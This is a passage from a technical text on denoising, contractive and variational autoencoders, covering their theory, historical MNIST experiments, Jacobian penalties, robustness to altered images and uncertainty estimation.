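Random damage nearly always moves an image off the data manifold, the sheet of plausible images, because many more directions lead away from the manifold than run along it. Training on damaged copies therefore teaches the network to move points back towards the manifold, with bigger steps for points that are farther away. Vincent and colleagues describe the denoising autoencoder as a way to learn the manifold.

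The toy network in the first section already did this for a straight line, because its one-number code could describe only points on the line. Training with denoising gets networks with wide codes to do the same, including for curved manifolds. Denoising cannot undo damage along the manifold, because if noise turns one plausible digit into another, the image contains no sign of the change.

The training loss compares reconstructions with clean inputs, so it does not directly require stable codes. A damaged 4 and a clean 4 could have quite different codes as long as the decoder turned both into the same 4. Three years later, the contractive autoencoder put a penalty on the encoder itself.

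### The classification experiments

In 2008, networks with several layers were hard to train from random starting weights. Vincent and colleagues used denoising to find better starting weights. They trained one denoising autoencoder on images, kept its encoder, and trained a second on the codes this encoder produced from clean images. They trained a third in the same way. They then stacked the three encoders, added an output layer, and trained the whole network on labelled images. For comparison, they did the same with plain autoencoders, which amounts to setting the damage to zero.

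Five of the eight tasks used MNIST digits, four of them with added rotation or distracting backgrounds. Each digit task had 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images for choosing settings such as the share of zeroed pixels, and 50,000 test images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

| Task | Plain | Denoising | Pixels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.46 | 2.80 | 10% |
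| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.29 | 10% |
| Digits on random pixels | 11.28 | 10.38 | 40% |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 23.00 | 16.68 | 25% |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds | 51.93 | 44.49 | 25% |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41 | 1.99 | 10% |
| Rectangles filled with images | 24.05 | 21.59 | 25% |
| Convex or non-convex shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 | 10% |

The largest gains came on digits with image backgrounds, where the error fell from 23.00 to 16.68 per cent, and from 51.93 to 44.49 per cent when the digits were also rotated. On convex shapes the error rose from 18.41 to 19.06 per cent, but Vincent and colleagues later described the difference as not statistically significant. Deep belief networks, the leading rival at the time, did much better than the denoising autoencoder on random-pixel backgrounds, with an error of 6.73 per cent.

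These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2010 paper, a network with three hidden layers and no such preparation misclassified more than 89 per cent of the rotated digits on image backgrounds, about as bad as guessing. But researchers soon found that well-chosen random starting weights were enough to train deep networks directly, as Bengio recounts in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013).

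These error rates are also only indirect evidence about fragility, because the experiments did not measure how far codes moved when inputs were damaged, and the final training on labels changed the encoders' weights. They are no evidence about calibration. An error rate only counts wrong labels, so it would be the same whether a network was 51 or 99 per cent sure of each one.

In one experiment in the 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues encoded a training digit and then used the decoder to generate several images from its code, with some randomness at each layer. The plain autoencoder's images were visibly degraded, while the denoising autoencoder's looked like real digits. The denoising autoencoder restored a missing hole in the loop of a 6. It also sometimes opened the loop of an 8, making it look like a 3, with nothing in the image to show the error, as with the plain autoencoder's false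 9.

### What the best denoiser computes

Many clean inputs could have produced a given damaged one. With squared error and Gaussian noise, a perfect denoiser outputs the average of those clean inputs, weighted by how probable each one is, because that average has the lowest expected squared error. If a damaged value came from 3 with probability 0.9 and from 5 with probability 0.1, the best output is 3.2.

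When the data are denser on one side of the damaged input, that side contributes more to the average, so the output moves towards it. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out how far. Let the damaged value be $x$ and a possible original $x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p$ be the density of the clean data. The average movement from $x$ is

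$$r(x) - x = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, p(x+\varepsilon)]}{\mathbb{E}[p(x+\varepsilon)]}.$$

For small noise, $p(x+\varepsilon)$ is about $p(x) + \varepsilon\, p'(x)$. The average of $\varepsilon$ is zero and the average of $\varepsilon^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the top of the fraction is about $\sigma^2 p'(x)$ and the bottom is about $p(x)$. Since $p'/p$ is the slope of $\ln p$,

$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\, \frac{d \ln p(x)}{dx}.$$

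With many pixels, the slope becomes a gradient, which points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The reconstruction minus the input therefore points towards more probable images, even though the network never receives the density.

Standard normal data provide a simple check of the approximation. Their log-density $\ln p(x)$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, so its slope is $-x$. With a noise variance of 0.1, the approximation gives $r(x) = x - 0.1x = 0.9x$. The exact answer is $x/1.1$, or about $0.909x$, because the data's variance of 1 and the noise's variance of 0.1 add up to 1.1. For an input of 2, the exact answer is about 1.818 and the approximation gives 1.8. The gap disappears if we replace the density of the clean data with that of the damaged data, whose log-slope at 2 is $-2/1.1$. This exact version, called Tweedie's formula, holds for Gaussian noise of any size,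 and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it a central place in the theory of modern image generators.

Alain and Bengio's formula describes an ideal network with unlimited data. It also assumes Gaussian noise and squared error. The 2008 experiments zeroed pixels and used cross-entropy, so the formula applies to them only by analogy. Alain and Bengio also show that training with small noise is roughly equivalent to penalising the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction function, which links denoising to the contractive autoencoder.

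### Stable near the data, fragile between clusters

Even a perfect denoiser can be fragile. Suppose the data take only two values, −1 and 1, equally often, and the noise variance is again 0.1. The best output is then

$$r(x) = \tanh(10x),$$

an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Near the data it is extremely stable: inputs of 0.9 and 1.1 both come back as 1.000 to three decimal places. Halfway between the two values, the curve is ten times as steep as a straight copy. Moving the input from −0.05 to 0.05 moves the output from −0.46 to 0.46. Denoising has removed the sensitivity around each value and concentrated it in the gap.

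The same example shows why the reconstruction error of a denoiser can miss an anomaly. At $x = 0$ the output is also 0, so the error is zero, even though 0 is midway between the two data values. In Alain and Bengio's terms, the error measures how steep the log-density is, and the log-density is as flat at a minimum as at a maximum. Bengio admits that he, like others, had believed the error would be small only near the data. A better-trained denoiser would still have this problem, because any path from one cluster to another has to cross a place where the arrows change direction. The meaningless mixture of a 0 and a 1 that a plain autoencoder failed to detect came from such a place.

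The ideal denoiser gives reasonable outputs even far from the data. For standard normal data, it maps an input of 100 to 90.9, with a squared error of about 83. For the two-value data, it maps 100 to 1. A real network may not produce either output, because damaged training inputs almost never fall that far from the data. They are sparse even in the middle of the gap between −1 and 1, since fewer than one in a thousand crosses the midpoint.

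Alain and Bengio trained denoising autoencoders on points along a flat spiral and drew an arrow from each input to its reconstruction. In the two runs they chose as the most visually appealing, the arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral, and the error was also small halfway between arms. In another run, the arrows pointed the right way near the spiral but were "out of control" elsewhere. A point that followed such arrows could end up at a place with no data nearby, where the network would reconstruct it almost perfectly.

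Alain and Bengio attributed the problem to noise so small that too few damaged examples landed far from the data. More noise usually solved it, but too much teaches the network a blurred version of the data. The user has to choose between detail near the data and coverage farther out, and any finite amount of noise leaves some region uncovered.

### The uncertainty that a denoiser leaves out

Like a plain autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder gives no measure of uncertainty. In the two-value example, the original at $x = 0$ must have been −1 or 1, but the output is their average, 0, which never occurs in the data and doesn't show that there were two possible originals.

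Some of the missing information can be recovered afterwards. In *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, Manor and Michaeli (2023) use the fact that, for the best denoiser, the variance of the possible originals equals the noise variance times the slope of the denoiser. At $x = 0$ the slope is 10, so the variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as for a coin toss between −1 and 1. For standard normal data the slope is 1/1.1 everywhere, which gives a variance of about 0.09. They also extend the method to whole images and, without retraining the denoiser, find the main ways the original might differ from the output. For noisy photographs of faces, these included the colour of a moustache and how far the mouth was open.

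The calculated variance measures uncertainty about the original input, assuming that it resembled the training data, but does not test that assumption. In the two-value example, the slope at $x = 100$ is practically zero, so the calculated variance is too. If noise had produced the 100, the original would almost certainly have been 1, so the calculation is correct, but it gives no warning that 100 is unlike the training data. For normally distributed data, the calculated variance is the same at 100 as at 0.

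*Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the rule holds for the true average but not for an arbitrary network, whose Jacobian may not correspond to any valid set of variances. Computing an exact value for every pixel also takes a lot of computation. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) reports that a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels requires 12,288 derivative calculations, one for each number in the image.

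Vincent and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a latent variable model would be a more natural way to handle missing values. Such a model computes a probability for each possible code given the visible pixels, so a badly damaged input can lead to a wide spread of codes. But this is slow, because the model usually has to sum over many possibilities again for every new input. They instead chose a fast encoder that gives a single code, and moved the computation into training. They also showed that their loss could be derived from a latent variable model in which the spread of codes for each damaged input is reduced to a single point. The variational autoencoder of 2013 restored the spread by training an encoder to estimate it in one pass.

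### Masked autoencoders and diffusion models

Researchers still train models on damaged inputs, though no longer for the purpose Vincent and colleagues proposed. The masked autoencoder, introduced in 2022, is a close descendant of the version that zeroes pixels. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes the standard method, in which engineers cut an image into patches, hide 75 per cent of them at random, train the model to predict the missing pixels, and count the error only on the hidden patches. They then discard the decoder and use the encoder for other tasks, much as in 2008.

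The averaging problem also persists. *Poincaré Vision Transformer, a foundational model to analyze Poincaré maps* (2026) applies a masked autoencoder to plots of where the paths of a moving system cross a surface. Each path has its own label, a list of numbers, and empty space has the label zero. When the visible pixels don't determine which path passes through a hidden pixel, training with squared error leads the network to output a weighted average of the candidate labels, which has a smaller magnitude than any real label. The program leaves a pixel empty if the output's magnitude is too small. This works as a sign of uncertainty only because the researchers know in advance what a valid label looks like. In a photograph, by contrast, a grey pixel could be an average of black and white or the correct value.

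Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, grew out of the denoising autoencoder with Gaussian noise. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats denoising and estimating the gradient of the log-density as two descriptions of the same information, the link that Alain and Bengio had studied. Because these models train on many noise levels, they avoid the kind of single compromise that caused trouble with the spiral. Training with large noise covers regions far from the data, while small noise supplies the detail. The outputs at high noise are still averages, which *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) notes can make them look blurry.

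Most current diffusion models predict the noise, or a mixture of noise and image, instead of the clean image. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, argue for returning to predicting the clean image. They give the same reason that Vincent and colleagues gave for denoising, which is that clean images lie near a low-dimensional manifold while noise fills the whole space. They tested this by embedding two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and training a network with layers only 256 units wide. The network produced reasonable samples when it predicted clean data and failed badly when it predicted noise or the mixture.

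## The contractive autoencoder of 2011: penalising sensitivity to the input

Denoising encourages stable reconstructions, but it encourages stable codes only indirectly. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, applied the demand for stability to the code itself. They trained on undamaged inputs and added a penalty to the loss that grows with the encoder's sensitivity:

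$$\text{loss} = L\big(x,\, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda\, \lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2, \qquad \lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The square root of this sum, $\lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F$, is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. For the toy encoder from the first section, whose Jacobian is (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If independent noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every pixel, the code moves by an average squared distance of about $\sigma^2$ times the sum.

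### Two ways to lower the penalty

Each number in the code came from a sigmoid unit, which computes a weighted sum $a_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$ and returns $z_j = s(a_j)$, where $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slope of this curve is

$$s'(a) = \frac{e^{-a}}{(1+e^{-a})^2} = s(a)\,(1-s(a)),$$

so by the chain rule $\partial z_j/\partial x_i = z_j(1-z_j)W_{ji}$. Squaring and adding gives

$$\lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \big(z_j(1-z_j)\big)^2 \sum_i W_{ji}^2.$$

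Computing the penalty takes about as long as computing the reconstruction error, so it adds little to training time.

A unit with the weights (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4, has a penalty of $0.25^2 \times 4 = 0.25$ when its output is 0.5. When its output is 0.99, the penalty is $0.0099^2 \times 4$, or about 0.0004. The weights are the same, but at 0.99 the unit is saturated, meaning it is on the nearly flat end of the curve. To reduce the penalty to 0.0004 with an output of 0.5, training would have to shrink the weight from 2 to about 0.08.

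Without the squashing curve, the hidden units cannot saturate. The factor $z_j(1-z_j)$ disappears, and the penalty becomes the sum of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. Vincent and colleagues had already found that weight decay could not do what denoising did.

### Why the code does not collapse

Minimising the penalty alone would give every input the same code. The reconstruction error prevents this, but only in directions where the data vary enough to affect reconstruction.

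Suppose the data vary in two independent directions, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.05 in the second. A linear autoencoder has one unit for each direction. The unit multiplies the coordinate by $c$, and the decoder multiplies the result by $c$ again, so the reconstruction is $c^2$ times the original. For a direction with variance $v$, the average loss is

$$v\,(1-c^2)^2 + \lambda c^2,$$

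which is smallest at $c^2 = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first direction gets $c^2 = 0.9$ and the second gets 0. The code ignores the second direction completely and keeps the first, though the reconstruction falls 10 per cent short even there.

In an image, the first direction might be the tilt of a digit and the second a faint speckle. If the code did not change with the tilt, the decoder could not reconstruct digits at slightly different tilts, and the error would rise sharply, whereas losing the speckle would barely raise it. A network with sigmoid units can also preserve different directions at different images, which is necessary when the data lie on a curved manifold.

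The example used the same $c$ in the encoder and the decoder. If the decoder had its own multiplier $d$, training could lead to $c = 0.01$ and $d = 100$, which would cut the penalty term to 0.00002 just by rescaling the code. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by tying the weights. The decoder uses the encoder's table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, so shrinking the encoder's weights also shrinks the decoder's. Alain and Bengio note that the method depends strongly on this constraint, which also makes the decoder less sensitive to changes in the code.

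### How small noise acts like a penalty

Denoising with small Gaussian noise has nearly the same effect as a Jacobian penalty. Bengio, Alain and Rifai (2012), in *Implicit Density Estimation by Local Moment Matching to Sample from Auto-Encoders*, give a short derivation. Let $r(x) = g(f(x))$ be the whole reconstruction function and $J_r$ its Jacobian. If the noise $\varepsilon$ is small,

$$r(x+\varepsilon) \approx r(x) + J_r(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

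The denoising loss compares this with the clean $x$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2 \;-\; 2\,(x-r(x))^\top J_r(x)\,\varepsilon \;+\; \lVert J_r(x)\,\varepsilon\rVert^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, each noise value has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the others, so the average is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $J_r$. The denoising loss is therefore approximately

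$$\lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_r(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ serves as $\lambda$. For standard normal data and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, both the minimiser of this penalised loss and the best denoiser are exactly $x/1.1$.

The derivation leaves out a term for the curvature of $r$, which *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) had kept in an earlier derivation. The term is $\sigma^2\,(r(x)-x)^\top \Delta r(x)$, where $\Delta r$ is the sum of the second derivatives of each output. It is small when the network reconstructs well and zero wherever the network is locally linear. If the reconstruction is poor and the network is strongly curved, adding noise is no longer equivalent to adding the penalty.

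More importantly, noise penalises the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction, while the contractive autoencoder penalises only that of the encoder. If an encoder has a slope of 0.1 and its decoder a slope of 10, the reconstruction has a slope of 1. Noise penalises the reconstruction's slope of 1, while the contractive loss penalises the encoder's slope of 0.1. Rifai and colleagues preferred to penalise the encoder because they meant to discard the decoder and use the codes for classification. They also worried that training might satisfy a penalty on the whole function by flattening the decoder, which would make it harder to reduce the reconstruction error. Their choice is less obviously right for someone who needs a stable output as well as a stable code.

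### The experiments of 2011

Rifai and colleagues trained single-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST images and on CIFAR-bw, a greyscale version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the average Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian on validation images and counted a unit as saturated if its output was below 0.05 or above 0.95. They then added an output layer and trained each network on labels, as Vincent and colleagues had done. The comparison included a restricted Boltzmann machine, the building block of the deep belief networks that competed with autoencoders at the time.

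| Training method | MNIST error (%) | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁴) | Saturated units (%) | CIFAR-bw error (%) | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14 | 0.73 | 86.4 | 47.86 | 2.40 |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18 | 0.86 | 17.8 | 54.81 | 4.94 |
| Boltzmann machine | 1.30 | 2.50 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Denoising, zeroed pixels | 1.57 | 7.87 | 68.2 | 49.03 | 4.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.68 | 5.00 | 13.0 | 55.03 | 34.9 |
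| Plain | 1.78 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 55.47 | 44.9 |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets. On MNIST it misclassified four fewer images out of 10,000 than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead on the photographs was larger, but it still misclassified nearly half of them.

The Jacobian norms are more direct evidence about fragility than the error rates. The contractive code was about 24 times less sensitive than the plain one on MNIST. Gaussian denoising came close to this without any explicit penalty, as expected from the Taylor argument, and with few saturated units.

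Rifai and colleagues found a strong correlation between a low Jacobian norm and a low classification error, but there were exceptions. On MNIST, weight decay gave a less sensitive code than zeroing pixels but a higher error. On CIFAR-bw, the two kinds of denoising had almost identical norms, yet their errors differed by nearly six percentage points.

They also stacked two contractive layers and tested them on seven of the harder tasks that Vincent and colleagues had used. The contractive network did clearly better than the three-layer denoising network of 2010 on plain digits, digits with image backgrounds (15.50 against 16.68 per cent error) and simple rectangles. It did clearly worse on digits with random-pixel backgrounds and on rotated digits with image backgrounds (45.23 against 43.76 per cent). The two networks tied on the other two tasks. Like the 2008 results, these figures are now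 mainly of historical interest.

### Which changes the code still follows

A small Jacobian could mean only that the whole code is on a smaller scale. To check, Rifai and colleagues plotted contraction curves. They generated random points at a fixed distance from a validation image, divided the distance between the codes by the distance between the inputs, and repeated this for larger distances. A change of scale alone would give the same ratio at every distance.

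For the plain autoencoder and those trained with weight decay or zeroed pixels, the ratio fell steadily with distance because more units saturated. For the contractive autoencoder, it rose at first and fell only beyond roughly the largest distance between two training examples, so the encoder was compressing the space around each example more than the space farther out. Adding a second contractive layer strengthened the contraction and extended it over a longer distance. But a random point near a digit is usually the same digit with noise added, so the curves don't show how far apart the codes of different digits are.

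The singular values of the encoder's Jacobian at a given input are the factors by which the encoder stretches or shrinks small changes in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Large values mark the changes the encoder still responds to. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. On CIFAR-bw, the contractive encoder had a few large singular values followed by a steep drop. The denoising encoder had the next steepest drop, and the plain and weight-decayed encoders showed no such pattern. Rifai and colleagues interpreted the few large values as corresponding to directions along the data manifold.

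*A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) used these directions to produce new images. The procedure decodes a code, encodes the result, adds a random step shaped by the Jacobian, and repeats. Because the step is longest in the directions with large singular values, the sequence should stay near the manifold while it moves from one plausible image to another.

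A low penalty does not guarantee stability against a deliberate search for a harmful input change, because the penalty depends only on the sum of the squared singular values. An encoder with one singular value of 1 and the rest zero has the same squared norm as an encoder with 100 singular values of 0.1. Random noise moves both codes equally far on average, but the worst small change moves the first code ten times as far as the second. The encoder needs some sensitivity to distinguish one digit from another, and the penalty does not differentiate between a large response needed for reconstruction and one that somebody could exploit.

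### Sensitivity between the training points

The loss measures the Jacobian only at training inputs. Suppose again that the data take only the values −1 and 1, and that we penalise the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction function. Any function that returns −1 at −1 and 1 at 1, and is flat at both points, has a loss of exactly zero, even if it rises to 100 between them. Denoising with noise of a fixed size would at least produce some training inputs between the two points.

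Real encoders have a limited number of smooth units, so they cannot represent most such functions, but they can still represent a sharp switch. The unit $z = s(20x - 10)$ from the first section has a squared slope of about 0.00004 at $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$. If the training data lie at those two points, the penalty is almost zero, even though the squared slope is 25 at $x = 0.5$. A unit with a weight of 2 and an output of 0.5 would have a much higher penalty at the training points, although its code never changes abruptly. Saturation can therefore lower the penalty by moving the sensitivity to inputs away from the training data.

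In *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011) widened the area of stability by adding a penalty on the encoder's second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian changes. They estimated this penalty by comparing the Jacobian at a training input with the Jacobian at slightly noisy copies. If the encoder is flat at an example and its slope changes slowly, it must stay fairly flat for some distance around that example. The protection still fades with distance and applies only to the encoder.

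Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction*, object that the penalty gives training no guidance where the encoder's derivatives are constant, as with the code $2x_1 + 2x_2$. This argument is weak because training changes the weights, not the inputs, and reducing both weights from 2 to 1 lowers the penalty from 8 to 2. Their alternative adds noise to the code, decodes it, encodes the result, and penalises the difference from the original code. It beat the contractive autoencoder in all of their classification comparisons, but they also trained it on damaged inputs, so the new penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

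Saturation also makes such a network harder to test. In 2017, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* proposed driving a classifier's units into saturation as a defence against deliberately altered images. A reply, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017), found that the gradients in such a network were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. The usual ways of altering an image follow the gradient, so they can fail even if a harmful alteration exists. The same caution applies to a contractive encoder with 86 per cent of its units saturated, because its Jacobian could be tiny even if a slightly larger change to the input would produce a large response.

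### Deliberately altered digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the penalty to classifiers rather than autoencoders. Penalising the Jacobian of the whole classifier required too much computation, so they penalised the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer before it. To test the penalty, they searched for the smallest change to each MNIST digit that made the classifier give a wrong label.

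The penalty increased the distortion needed to fool the networks. For Gu and Rigazio's smallest network, the average distortion needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error on unaltered digits rose from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent. For a convolutional network, the distortion rose from 0.095 to 0.106. With enough distortion, every altered digit still fooled the networks. Gu and Rigazio regarded this as unavoidable and measured progress by the size of the change required.

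Plain noise also produced much of the gain. In a network with two layers of 200 units, the required distortion was 0.087 with ordinary training, 0.095 with Gaussian noise on the inputs, 0.099 with noise on every layer, and 0.102 with the contractive penalty. Combining the penalty with input noise gave 0.108. The differences are small enough that the Taylor link between noise and contraction seems to describe these networks reasonably well.

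The same experiments exposed a weakness in using denoising as a filter. Placing a denoising autoencoder in front of the smallest classifier cut its error on altered digits from 99.9 to 5.0 per cent. But when Gu and Rigazio searched for new alterations against the two networks together, they found that even smaller ones worked than those that had fooled the classifier alone.

Later work penalised the Jacobian of a classifier's whole input-output function. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the penalty in a second round of training, after the network was accurate, and reported greater resistance to three standard attacks on MNIST and on small colour photographs. Training on altered images as well improved the results further. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reported better resistance to both random and deliberate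 changes to the input, with little or no loss of accuracy. These results support the idea that a smaller Jacobian makes a network less fragile, but they do not show that penalising an encoder alone protects an autoencoder's output. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, also notes that many stronger attacks had appeared since Gu and Rigazio's tests.

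### Unfamiliar inputs

A contractive autoencoder returns one code and one reconstruction, with no estimate of uncertainty. The encoder's Jacobian cannot replace that estimate, because it can be very small both close to the training data and far from them. For example, the unit $s(20x-10)$ has a slope of practically zero at $x = 100$, so its output is even more stable there than at a training input of 0.9. Manor and Michaeli's rule for recovering a variance from a denoiser does not apply either, because it requires the slope of the whole reconstruction and a known amount of noise.

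Reconstruction error is still the contractive autoencoder's only built-in way to flag unfamiliar inputs, and it can still miss some of them. Alain and Bengio proved that a small penalty on the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction function leads to the same density gradient that a denoising autoencoder estimates. That gradient can be zero midway between two clusters, so the reconstruction error can vanish there too, and they expect this of regularised autoencoders in general.

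Too much contraction may make a network worse at reconstructing new inputs. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues argue in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) that ordinary autoencoders are already contractive near their training data because of weight decay, narrow codes and the usual choice of starting weights. They decoded a code, encoded the result, and repeated this until the code stopped changing. In the linear example above, each pass keeps 90 per cent of the coordinate, so every input would eventually reach zero. A trained network usually has many such end points.

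Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers on digits, clothing and photographs. With codes of 16 numbers or fewer, the end points tended to resemble individual training images, and the error on new images was higher. They attribute this to excessive regularisation, because a narrow code limits how many directions of change in the input can affect the output. They varied the code's width, not Rifai's penalty, so this is only indirect evidence about contractive autoencoders. They also found that the path a code takes towards its end point can help to identify unfamiliar inputs, so users need not rely on the reconstruction error alone.

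For finding anomalies, a penalty that pulls the Jacobian towards zero may be the wrong one. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, point out that it conflicts with the need to reproduce normal variation faithfully, the same conflict that left the linear example 10 per cent short. They train a network to repair artificial defects in photographs of manufactured goods, and add identical Gaussian noise to the input and to the target. Repeating the Taylor expansion with noise on both sides replaces the penalty $\lVert J_r\rVert_F^2$ with

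$$\lVert J_r - I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian of a perfect copy. On its own, this penalty would encourage the network to copy defects as well. The repair task counteracts that, so the network learns to keep normal variation and remove the rest.

On MVTec AD, a set of images of real industrial defects, the method reached an AUC of 0.999 for identifying defective items and 0.994 for locating the damaged pixels. Bauer and Müller report that the noise improved detection and localisation. But most of the training signal came from artificial defects designed to resemble real ones, so the scores do not measure how the network would respond to a completely different kind of image.

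Engineers still use the original encoder penalty. *XAInomaly* (2025) applies it in a deep autoencoder to detect anomalies in mobile network traffic. *COLA* (2025), a method for teaching a model new tasks in sequence, uses contractive autoencoders because they were consistently more stable in its experiments than alternatives such as variational autoencoders.

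## The variational autoencoder of 2013: codes as probability distributions

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assigns each input a probability distribution over codes, whereas a contractive autoencoder still assigns it a single code. The distribution is usually a bell curve for each number in the code, with its own centre and spread. Two groups developed the design independently. Kingma and Welling named it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra published nearly the same method a few weeks later in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014).

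### What the designers set out to do

Both groups wanted to fit latent variable models, which explain each observation by hidden causes, to large datasets; they were not trying to repair the autoencoder. Kingma and Welling list three problems they wanted to solve: finding weights that fit the data, so that the model could generate artificial examples; inferring the hidden causes of a given input, for use as a compact representation; and using the distribution of the inputs for tasks such as removing noise and filling in missing parts of an image. Existing methods were too slow on large datasets or required formulas that do not exist for neural networks. The resemblance to an autoencoder appeared once they had written down the training objective.

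Rezende and colleagues mention "uncertainty estimation" in their first paragraph, as one of several uses of probabilistic models in general. The account of the VAE as a cure for fragility and overconfidence came later. Miani and colleagues put it most clearly in 2022, writing that the VAE addresses unstable codes and missing uncertainty "directly", before asking whether its uncertainty can be trusted. Their claim fairly describes the design, which includes two probability distributions that a plain autoencoder lacks. But neither of the original papers measured how far codes moved when inputs changed, or whether the stated uncertainty matched the errors.

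### The prior, the decoder and the posterior

The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution of codes before any input is given, usually a standard normal distribution for each number in the code. The decoder turns a code into a distribution over inputs, $p(x \mid z)$. For grey pixels this is typically a Gaussian centred on the reconstruction $g(z)$, and for black-and-white pixels it is a probability of white for each pixel. To generate an image, a program samples a code from the prior, decodes it, and either samples the pixels from the resulting distribution or displays its mean.

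Encoding runs the other way, from an input to the codes that could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

If the decoder is linear with Gaussian noise, the posterior can be computed exactly. For example, if $x$ is $z$ plus noise with a variance of 0.1, the posterior is a bell curve with centre $x/1.1$ and variance $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. If the decoder is a neural network, the integral has no formula. Approximating it on a grid with 100 values for each number in a 20-number code would take $10^{40}$ points. Drawing random codes from the prior is not much better, because nearly all of them decode to some other image. Rezende and colleagues plotted the posteriors of MNIST digits for a two-number code and found that very few draws from the prior landed where the posterior was high.

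Both groups therefore trained an encoder to approximate the posterior. For each input, it outputs a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the code, which together define the approximate posterior $q(z \mid x)$. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each input, whereas an encoder needs only one pass, even for an input outside the training set. This is faster but less accurate. In the plots by Rezende and colleagues, bell curves with independent components covered the right areas but missed the correlation between the two numbers in the code.

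### Deriving the evidence lower bound

Training should raise $\ln p(x)$ for the real data, but $p(x)$ contains the integral that nobody can compute. The solution is to raise a lower bound. Since $\ln p(x)$ does not depend on the code, averaging it over codes drawn from $q$ leaves it unchanged. Replacing $p(x)$ with $p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ and then multiplying and dividing by $q(z \mid x)$ gives

$$\ln p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right].$$

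The last term is the KL divergence between the approximate and the true posterior, which is never negative. The term before it is therefore a lower bound on $\ln p(x)$, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ splits it into two parts:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation rewards good reconstruction from randomly drawn codes, and the KL term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior. A computer can evaluate both terms. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) explain that raising the bound tends both to improve the fit to the data and to bring the approximate posterior closer to the true one.

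A code with only two values, A and B, shows how the bound works. Suppose the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, and the decoder gives a certain image a probability of 0.08 from A and 0.02 from B. Then $p(x)$ is 0.05, its logarithm is −3.00, and the true posterior gives A a probability of 0.8. If the encoder assigns A and B equal probability, the KL term is zero and the ELBO is the average of ln 0.08 and ln 0.02, which is −3.22. If it assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, matching the true posterior, the reconstruction term rises to −2.80 and the KL term subtracts 0.19, so the ELBO equals $\ln p(x)$, or −3.00.

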